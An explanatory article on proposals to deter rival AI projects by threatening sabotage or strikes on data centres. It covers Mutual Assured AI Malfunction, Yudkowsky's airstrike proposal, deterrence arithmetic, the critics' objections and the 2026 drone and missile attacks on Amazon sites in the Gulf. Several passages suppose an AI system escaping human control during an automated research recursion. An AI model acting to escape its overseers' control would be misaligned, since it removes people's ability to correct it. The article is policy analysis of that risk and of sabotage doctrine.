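# Attacking a rival's AI data centres as a deterrent, and the norms against it

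## Background: AI data centres, deterrence and the proposal to threaten them

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The most powerful models depend on a fairly small number of these sites. Since 2023 several writers have proposed that governments exploit that dependence. A state that feared a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage or bomb the data centres behind it, and the threat alone might deter the rival from pursuing the project. Armed forces struck data centres in 2026, during wars already under way. Different rules would apply to a peacetime attack meant to stop an AI project.

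### What an AI data centre is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry through satellite images and building permits, defines an AI data centre as a group of neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware made for AI. As a rule of thumb, the buildings are less than 10 km apart. The hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once, or custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

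Ordinary cloud data centres, which store files and host websites and payment systems, look much like AI data centres from outside, and some sites do both jobs. Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) gives the example of two sites, owned by the Russian internet company Yandex, that Ukrainian drones hit in October 2026. The sites held supercomputers but also ran everyday services, and Russians lost email, payments and navigation. An attacker who wanted only to stop an AI training project could unintentionally cause similar damage.

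An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, so that the output gradually improves. For the largest models, tens of thousands of chips or more work together for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the finished weights onto chips and computing answers to users' requests. Each request needs only a few chips, so a company can spread the work over many places. Training and inference are less separate than they were, because developers now also improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. The distinction still matters for sabotage, because damage during training interrupts the project, whereas the owner can copy finished weights to another site.

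### Few, large and fixed

Large sites suit AI training because the chips must constantly exchange results, and short cables within one campus carry that traffic faster and more cheaply than long-distance links. Epoch AI notes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The largest known site late in 2026 is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts and that its chips together match about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI hardware. In August 2024, the largest known site matched about 80,000. Next come Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city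 of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures are outside estimates rather than company disclosures, and Epoch expects about four in five of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

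In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put 44% of the world's AI computing capacity at 86 sites. The rest was at sites Epoch had not yet mapped, so the 86 are far from a complete list of what a saboteur would have to reach. Most of the large sites are in the United States, and the imbalance seems likely to last. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that North America accounted for 80% of the power planned in 2025 proposals for giant data centres. China's known sites are much smaller. In early November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Mutual threats against data centres would therefore put far more American than Chinese hardware at risk, at least among the sites that outsiders know about.

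Even the smaller sites are expensive. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Horinger at about $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, though assuming equal costs is crude because chips and building costs differ between the two countries. Martin writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are costly and laborious to build.

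Two facts weaken the case for threatening data centres as a deterrent. The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rich state could rebuild if it could get the chips. Data centres also don't correspond one-to-one with AI projects, since a site can serve many users at once and a project may outgrow any one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, on current trends, the largest training run could within two years use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, more than any site holds today.

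### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can deter by punishment, which means threatening to harm the rival even if it gets what it wants, or by denial, which means convincing the rival that its attempt will fail. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, gives an example of each. Economic sanctions against an invader are punishment, and arming the threatened country so that it can resist is denial.

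A threat to sabotage an AI project works in both ways at once. For example, a hypothetical state A wants to train an AI system that would let it dominate its rivals. It values success at 100, expects to spend 40 and puts its chance of success at 80%. The expected gain is 80, or 40 after costs, so A goes ahead.

State B now announces that it will wreck the data centre if training begins. Suppose that A fully believes this:

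- A lowers its chance of success from 80% to 50%. This is denial. The project is still worth 10, and A would still go ahead.
- A also expects to lose buildings, chips and the commercial services that share the site, a further loss that it puts at 15. This is punishment. The project is now worth minus 5, and A gives it up.

Small changes in the assumptions undo this result. If A could resume training at another site within weeks, its chance of success might fall only to 70%. The project would then be worth 15 even after the punishment, and B would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as A's power grid or its wider economy. MIRI considers that shift towards punishment much more dangerous because it carries a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

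How well a threat deters depends as much on whether the target believes it as on the damage it would do. A threat is credible when its target thinks the other side has the means to carry it out and would do so despite the harm to itself. If A saw only a one in ten chance that B would act, the same threat would reduce the project's value by 4.5 instead of 45, which would hardly affect A's decision. The threat also needs a red line, meaning a stated act that triggers the response, and B must be able to tell when A has crossed it. In the example, the red line is the start of training, which is easy to state but may be hard to observe from abroad.

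### Four kinds of attack, and the rules that govern them

A kinetic attack does physical damage with weapons such as drones, missiles or bombs. A cyberattack uses computer networks to disrupt, degrade or destroy its target. Copying a rival's data without disrupting anything is cyber espionage, which states treat differently from an attack. An attack, whether kinetic or cyber, can happen in peacetime or during a war, which gives four cases.

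| | In peacetime | During a war |
|---|---|---|
| **Kinetic** | A missile hits a rival's data centre while the two states are at peace | Drones hit a data centre in the course of fighting, as in the Gulf and Russia in 2026 |
| **Cyber** | Malicious code spoils a training run or shuts down the cooling | A network operation disables a data centre while the fighting goes on |

The two columns raise different legal questions. In peacetime, the law on the use of force, chiefly the UN Charter, determines whether a state may resort to force. Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict determines what either side may attack and how, whoever started it. Both would apply to a missile strike in peacetime, because the strike would itself begin an armed conflict. Evidence from one column is also hard to apply to the other. A state at war has already accepted the risk of retaliation that a peacetime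 attacker would take on, so its willingness to bomb a data centre is weak evidence of what it would do in peacetime.

A kinetic strike is visible at once and usually indicates who launched it. A cyberattack may be mistaken for an ordinary fault, which makes it easier to carry out quietly but harder to use as a public warning.

A pre-emptive attack answers an imminent danger, such as an army massed at the border with orders to cross, while a preventive attack aims at a danger that may arise later. Sabotage of an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because the project has not been used to attack anyone and may never produce the feared system. A project days from completion would soon give its owner that capability, which one could argue is an imminent danger, but the owner might not use it to attack.

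International law binds states through treaties and through custom, meaning general practice that states accept as legally required. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, bound the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences. A norm is a shared expectation of proper conduct, and it may exist without a legal duty. No treaty that binds the nuclear powers forbids all first use of nuclear weapons, yet no state has used one in war since 1945, and many people regard first use as taboo. Breaking a non-binding norm is not in itself illegal, but a state that does so may damage its reputation, lose the cooperation of other states or encourage them to follow its example.

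### Where the idea came from

The proposal reached a wide audience through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who believes that AI systems much more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for TIME magazine, he called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear war less than a breach of the ban.

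Yudkowsky returned to the passage in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wrote that he had meant force used by states, with conventional weapons and after diplomacy had failed, to protect a ban already in place. He rejected violence by individuals as unlawful, and as useless because every other data centre would keep running. Under his proposal, the specialised chips would sit in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Everyone would know in advance what would trigger an attack, with the aim that nobody ever has to carry one out.

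In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call such attacks both "preventive" and "preemptive", but their historical precedents are preventive: Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

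Both proposals assume, as MIRI states explicitly, that outsiders can detect dangerous progress in AI and interrupt it before it is complete. They differ on almost everything else. Yudkowsky's airstrike enforces a common ban that also binds the states carrying it out, whereas under MAIM each state acts for itself and continues to compete. Yudkowsky would treat building any unsupervised cluster as an offence. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave ordinary AI services alone and act only against projects that threaten to upset the balance of power. They prefer cyberattacks and think kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary.

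They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, that nobody could verify compliance, and that states would break such treaties "without the threat of force". Yudkowsky agrees that force is needed, which is why his proposed treaty would be enforced by airstrikes. Their doubt about verification applies to his treaty too, since an airstrike can punish only a breach that somebody has detected. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats an internationally agreed halt and a "Threat of Sabotage" world as separate futures, and finds an acceptable level of risk only in the halt.

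The likely target also differs. In Yudkowsky's test case, North Korea has stolen chips and built an unmonitored data centre, and the United States and China both demand that it shut the site down. In MAIM, the United States and China threaten each other.

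## The argument that threats of sabotage would deter

MAIM depends on five claims, and if any one of them fails the threat loses most of its force. Hendrycks and colleagues don't number their premises, but the argument runs like this:

1. A state with a large enough lead in AI could gain lasting dominance over all others, or could lose control of the system it had built, with disastrous results for everyone.
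2. Rival states would rather sabotage the project than accept either outcome.
3. The state running the project cannot reliably prevent the sabotage.
4. Rivals can see a bid for dominance early enough to stop it.
5. Every state knows all this, and therefore holds back.

The first premise concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think a state would most plausibly build it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Suppose a country with a six-month lead starts a recursion, and its AI systems do ten years' worth of ordinary research every year. By the time the other country reaches the same starting point, the leader will be ahead by five years' worth of ordinary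 research.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the leader to use such a gap to develop new weapons, and perhaps a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. They also expect people to have little oversight of a recursion, which creates a danger of losing control. A rival would therefore have reason to fear the project whether it went well or badly. Promises would do little to ease that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise that superintelligence was for peaceful use.

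For the third premise, they point to the data centres, which are too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies had lax security in 2025, that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a developer down. For the fourth premise, they cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

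Hendrycks and colleagues present all this as already true. One heading in their paper is "MAIM Is the Default", and they write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". That sentence combines two claims. The first is that large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage today, which is plausible because the sites are large and few. The second is that this vulnerability already leads governments to restrain themselves, which needs evidence about what governments think and do.

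### The ladder, and the measures meant to keep it steady

A state that feared a rival's AI project would have many options short of missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the full range of options as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, to find out what the rival is doing. The next is covert sabotage, which might degrade a training run, followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre or the services it depends on, and then kinetic attacks on data centres. The top rung is wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat kinetic attack as a last resort and call it "likely unnecessary", and in an appendix they deny advocating attacks.

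MIRI sees two advantages in an escalation ladder. The target can back down before things get worse, and the attacker can show its resolve step by step, which matters when others are unsure it will carry out its threats. An attacker may also have to try the milder measures to learn whether they work.

Espionage, the lowest rung of the ladder, can do more than gather information. If a spy copies the weights of a rival's model, the gap between the two states narrows, which weakens the reason to attack. In a reply beneath a critical article, apparently one of the MAIM authors suggests counting such theft as a form of maiming. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* extends the ladder upward to include destroying the factories and suppliers that produce AI chips.

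The preference for cyberattacks depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other quiet sabotage, only the kinetic threat would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to manage the standoff, and propose several measures:

- Make the ladder common knowledge, so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
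- Build up the means to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that nobody needs to bomb them.
- Put large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos.
- Separate threatening projects from ordinary AI services, through inspections that may themselves use AI.
- Keep AI chips away from rogue states and extremist groups, which may not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

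Hendrycks and Khoja also call for talks to clarify and revise the red lines, and for restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage when a rival might see that protection as a drastic escalation. As Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, this implies that a government that preferred MAIM to an American race would deliberately not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity for AI. Such restraint would be hard to justify at home, because a data centre that a foreign intelligence service can break into may also be open to criminals and to states that have no part in the understanding.

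Separating threatening projects from ordinary ones may prove harder still. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), observe that civilian and military uses of AI are closely intertwined and often work identically. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look deep into a state's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on markers, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Such markers would not solve the problem for MAIM, because the project it is meant to stop could be a civilian company's research programme.

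### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first attack. Under MAD, the threat is to destroy a whole society after its government has attacked, whereas under MAIM it is to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
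|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the response** | A nuclear attack | Progress towards AI dominance |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **What the response destroys** | The attacker's society | The AI project, at least at first |
| **What each side must keep** | Weapons that survive a first attack | The ability to reach the other's project |
| **What counts as success** | No nuclear war | Some years without a destabilising AI project |

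Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make MAD effective. They find four of them missing from MAIM: a clear red line, a clear view of the other side's progress towards it, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, because nobody knows whether the means of retaliation would survive an attack with advanced AI, whether a maiming attack would work, or whether the owner of an advanced AI system could control it as reliably as states have controlled warheads.

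Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this objection judges MAIM as retaliation, when it is a form of pre-emption. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that sabotages a project before completion doesn't need forces that can survive a devastating first attack. The threat also doesn't require the victim to identify the saboteur, since a developer who expects sabotage from somewhere already has a reason to hesitate.

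Given this answer, some of the seven features no longer matter, but others matter more. Under MAD, a government can wait until missiles are in the air. It loses little by waiting to see whether the alarm is false, because its own weapons would survive a strike. Under MAIM, it must judge a capability that doesn't yet exist, and if it waits too long it may lose the chance to act. A clear red line and a clear view of the rival therefore matter more than under MAD. Anonymity also becomes a problem, because a state that hides its part in an attack cannot easily tell the victim what to stop doing, or promise that the attacks will end once the victim complies.

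Mazarr makes a broader objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND. He argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM's structure differs significantly from that of Cold War deterrence. They hope only that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they can verify.

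### When a state would strike

Some simple arithmetic shows what the threat depends on. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure these quantities.

State B fears state A's AI project. B would lose L if the project succeeded, and a strike would cut the chance of success by D. The strike has a direct cost to B of K, such as the loss of hacking tools that work only once. It also brings a chance e of a wider war, in which B would lose W. B gains by striking when

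D × L > K + e × W

If L = 100, D = 0.3, K = 5, e = 0.1 and W = 200, a strike prevents an expected loss to B of 30 and causes an expected loss of 25, so B strikes. If the strike cut A's chance of success by only 0.2, it would prevent a loss of 20 and still cause one of 25, so B would not strike. B gains from striking only if the cut is greater than 0.25.

A's overall chance of success doesn't appear in the condition, but it limits how large D can be. If B thinks the project has only a 20% chance of success, even a perfect attack cannot cut that chance by more than 0.2, and B does not attack. B's leaders therefore have to believe premise 1 before the other premises matter.

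On this arithmetic, B seems more likely to carry out attacks lower on the ladder. Suppose that a covert cyberattack has a direct cost of 2 and carries a 2% chance of war. The total cost is 6, and B would act for any cut above 0.06. But the attacks B would most readily carry out may barely set the project back, and so give A little reason to abandon it.

A can work on the same condition from the other side. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into denial, punishment and reassurance, and each one changes a different part of the condition:

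- With denial, A hardens, hides or duplicates its data centres. If D falls from 0.3 to 0.2, B no longer strikes.
- With punishment, A promises to retaliate. If the chance of war rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the strike costs B 45 and saves it 30.
- With reassurance, A makes its success less frightening, for example by sharing the technology. If L falls from 100 to 80, the strike saves B 24 and costs it 25.

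### When the rival would hold back

B's willingness to strike is only half of deterrence, because A must also change course. Suppose that A gains G if it carries on and B does nothing, and loses H if B strikes. Let s be the chance, in A's estimate, that B strikes. A holds back when

s × H > (1 − s) × G

With H = 50 and G = 100, s must exceed two thirds. At exactly two thirds, both sides come to about 33.

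That threshold is hard to reach, because s is the chance that B both notices the project in time and is willing to act. If A puts the first at 90% and the second at 70%, s is only 63%, and A goes ahead. A is also relying on its own estimates, which may be wrong. If B is ready to strike but A believes it is bluffing, deterrence fails and B attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose less risky research methods to avoid provoking its rivals. Both would reduce G. If G fell from 100 to 80, the threshold would drop to about 62%, and A's estimate of 63% would be just high enough to make A stop. The effect would vanish if the protection worked well enough to make A less afraid of an attack.

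### Why the threat needs an assurance

The second condition has a hidden assumption, which is that stopping is safe and costs A nothing. A state that gives up its project may watch its rival finish first, which is the outcome that premise 1 makes so frightening. It may also suffer an attack anyway, from a rival that doubts it has really stopped or simply wants to keep it behind. If C stands for the cost of stopping, the condition becomes

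s × H > (1 − s) × G + C

If C is 20, s must exceed 80% instead of two thirds. If C is 50, the same as the loss from an attack, s would have to exceed 100%, so no threat against the project can work, even if A is certain that B will carry it out.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make nearly this objection in words in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They write, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses its programme either way. A state that stops early does keep the money it has not yet spent, but if only the project is at stake, that difference may be too small to sway a government that thinks its survival depends on winning. B can then threaten more than the project, which raises H and the risk of war, or make stopping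 safer, which lowers C.

Stopping would be safer for A if it had assurance that it would not be overtaken and that it would not be attacked. MAIM offers some of the first assurance because it is symmetric. If A stops, it can still threaten to sabotage B's project, so B cannot simply race past. That protection depends on A's ability to see and reach B's data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and capacity for sabotage. A state with poor intelligence about its rival would take a much larger risk by stopping than a state with good intelligence.

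Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. An agreed slowdown would lower C for both sides, provided that each could verify the other's compliance.

Assurances about the future are harder to give. Delaney doubts that a promise not to use a decisive lead to overthrow the Chinese government would bind the United States once no other country could exert pressure on it. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI itself, by instructing it not to help overthrow foreign governments or let anyone create a successor without the same safeguard. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly.

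The second promise, not to attack a state that has stopped, also depends on verification. A will still have its chips after it halts the project, so B may fear that A is only waiting to resume it. Inspections could settle the question, but MIRI considers the plan for getting them circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI thinks a state might have to threaten things unrelated to the dangerous project to get inspections, and expects other states to resist that as blackmail. It also calls for research on pairing threats with rewards, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

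### Which premise each critic rejects

Three critiques shaped the debate in 2025. The earliest was the RAND commentary. Mazarr restated its objections in his later essay and added a doubt about the first premise. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote the second critique. The third, by MIRI, tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence: three about red lines, two about whether the threat is believable, and two about whether the target has more to lose than to gain and takes such losses into account. Together the critics dispute all five premises, though they don't all share any one objection.

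| Premise | Wildeford and Delaney | MIRI | Mazarr and his RAND co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. A big lead brings dominance or disaster** | The lead may stay small, and rivals may steal the model | Largely accepts it | Mazarr expects power to shift in many uneven steps |
| **2. Rivals would rather sabotage** | They may not recognise the danger, or may fear war more | Doubts the will to use open force | Intelligence would be too poor to justify starting a war |
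| **3. Nobody can reliably prevent sabotage** | Developers could move, disperse or bury their projects | Sabotage would delay a project, not stop it | Neither state could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons |
| **4. Rivals can see a bid in time** | Progress is gradual and easy to hide | The proposed red line comes too late and is hard to monitor | No obvious threshold exists |
| **5. States therefore hold back** | The United States could harden its projects and threaten retaliation | The prize may outweigh the threatened loss | Stopping costs about as much as an attack |

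Other critics have focused on single premises. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) challenges the fourth, arguing that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disputes part of the first. He doubts that even very advanced AI could destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or stop all its missiles. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network.

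If Fearon is right, a state with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's lead than MAIM assumes. But its leaders may disagree. Mueller observes that a government could attack merely because it believes a rival is close to a disarming strike, even if the strike is a technical fantasy. So falling behind may be less dangerous than MAIM assumes, but the risk of a preventive attack remains. Loss of control is a separate worry, which Wildeford and Delaney share with MAIM's proponents.

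What critics propose instead depends largely on their view of the first premise. MIRI, which takes the danger seriously, wants the red line drawn earlier than automated AI research. It considers that about the latest point at which a rival could react, and a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. A limit on making advanced chips, or on gathering them in large data centres, would be easier to monitor, though it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

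Mazarr does not expect a sudden threshold, and would do away with the threat. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect their data centres by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter attacks. These proposals conflict with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hardening makes a strike less attractive to B and less frightening to A, so it lowers the risk of war but also removes a restraint on the AI race.

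Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slowing AI development would make it safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AI matches human abilities across the board, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. If Kreps is right, a doctrine that slowed AI could prolong the period in which a mistaken attack is most likely.

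Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards rash attacks with or without a doctrine, so agreed escalation ladders, talks and inspections are better than improvising. This argument is persuasive if states would turn to sabotage anyway. But if their leaders don't yet see a rival's AI project as a threat to survival, promoting the doctrine could help convince them that it is. Delaney lists raising China's concern about the race among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour.

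They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. The example shows that a vague threat can coexist with restraint, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A blackout is also unmistakable, whereas a recursion could begin inside a company's research department with few signs visible from outside.

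Delaney is the only one of these writers to put numbers on the argument. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and gives three estimates, each assuming that the previous step has happened:

- about 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- about 60% that China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months;
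- about 60% that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25% chance of being right as a prediction. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, and the second requires that attacks actually take place. A strict reading of it would therefore exclude a case in which the United States held back because it expected attacks and none took place, even though the doctrine would have worked as intended.

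### Whether any government has adopted it

No government appears to have declared MAIM as its policy. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that nations did not yet operate under clear MAIM principles, and Mazarr later found that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in those terms. American officials and AI executives assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Both countries were investing at what he calls a breakneck pace, which suggests that fear of sabotage was not yet holding them back.

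Evidence on Chinese views is thin and mostly second-hand. According to Mazarr, most accounts of official thinking agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual, value using AI as much as building the most capable model, and expect lasting influence from models that anyone may download and adapt. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that the present kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. A government that held these views would have little reason to attack an American data centre, and might not expect an attack on its own.

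In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who appears to be a MAIM co-author concedes that the paper could have been clearer about whether it was describing the world or recommending a policy. According to the reply, the paper describes a world in which states can already spy on and cripple projects that need vast concentrations of chips, and have an incentive to do so if a rival's lead grows large or its project looks likely to escape control. It recommends that states preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. In 2025 MIRI asked why, if the incentive is so strong, nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage beyond export controls. It did not say what would have to change before Washington or Beijing began to make such threats.

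## Attacks on data centres in the wars of 2026

Armed forces attacked data centres more than two dozen times in 2026, in Iran's war with the United States and Israel and in Russia's war against Ukraine. In public, they cited military communications, retaliation and links to an enemy as their reasons. None mentioned stopping a frontier AI project (an attempt to build the world's most capable models), and both wars were already under way. The attacks therefore test MAIM only indirectly, but they show how much damage drones and missiles cause, how well customers recover, and how governments and companies respond to the prospect of more attacks.

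NBC News estimated that there had been 27 attacks by 17 October. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), calls that estimate conservative. Any total depends on what counts as a data centre. Russia's lists of targets include server halls, internet exchanges and a mobile operator's offices, and one Russian site that Ukraine hit was apparently still under construction.

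The attacks were new mainly in their number and in their focus on commercial sites. In *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, the Slovenian newspaper Delo calls Iran's strikes of 1 March the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data centre. But Microsoft reported in 2022, as CEOBS notes, that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* makes the narrower and more defensible claim that Iran's March strikes were among the first deliberate attacks on commercial data centres that served civilians.

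### Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider.

AWS at first said only that objects had struck a data centre, causing sparks and a fire, and that the fire service had cut the power, including the backup generators, while it fought the fire. According to Geo News' *AWS outage reported in UAE after unidentified objects struck data centre*, the company did not link the damage to Iran and expected recovery to take several hours. AWS was still repairing the sites six months later.

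Sources differ on whether Iran also aimed at AWS in Bahrain that month. AWS said that drones directly struck the two UAE sites, but that in Bahrain a drone landed close to a data centre and damaged it. Tom's Hardware counts Bahrain among the deliberate attacks, while Delo considers the intention unclear. AWS's description is consistent with a drone aimed either at the data centre or at something beside it.

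The fire and the efforts to contain it added to the harm from the explosions. According to AWS, as cited by Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, the strikes damaged the buildings, interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centres, so that a customer whose data is in several zones can keep working if one fails. This arrangement is meant for local accidents. In Bahrain, the war disabled one zone in March and a second in April, after which the whole region became unavailable. All three zones in the UAE suffered some disruption. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand", according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

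The effects lasted for months:

- By 30 April, AWS listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, several of them since early March. It had stopped billing customers there and expected repairs to take several more months, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported.
- On 15 September, AWS said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones. Data that customers kept only in those places is gone for good, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.
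- AWS promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

AWS began advising customers to move their work out of Bahrain after the March damage, and most had done so before the second zone failed. In the UAE, it said that "most customers" had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that they could still reach, but it did not say how many had not. The Times of Israel reports that some banking operations suffered in March, but its only source for this is one unnamed person.

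The fighting eased in the spring, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but the agreement broke down within weeks. On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central data site in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) that the IRGC described the attack as a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant.

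*Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that Bahrain, the United States and Amazon did not immediately comment, and that nobody could independently verify the IRGC's claim. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* later reported the missile strike as fact but attributed the word "destroyed" to Iranian state media. Either way, the strike probably had little further effect on customers, because Amazon's Bahrain region had been out of service since April.

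### Iran's threats

In March the IRGC also declared the regional premises of 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, Intel and Cisco, "legitimate targets" (凤凰网, *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图*, 2026). In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, an AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi. A map in the video, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", purported to show the site.

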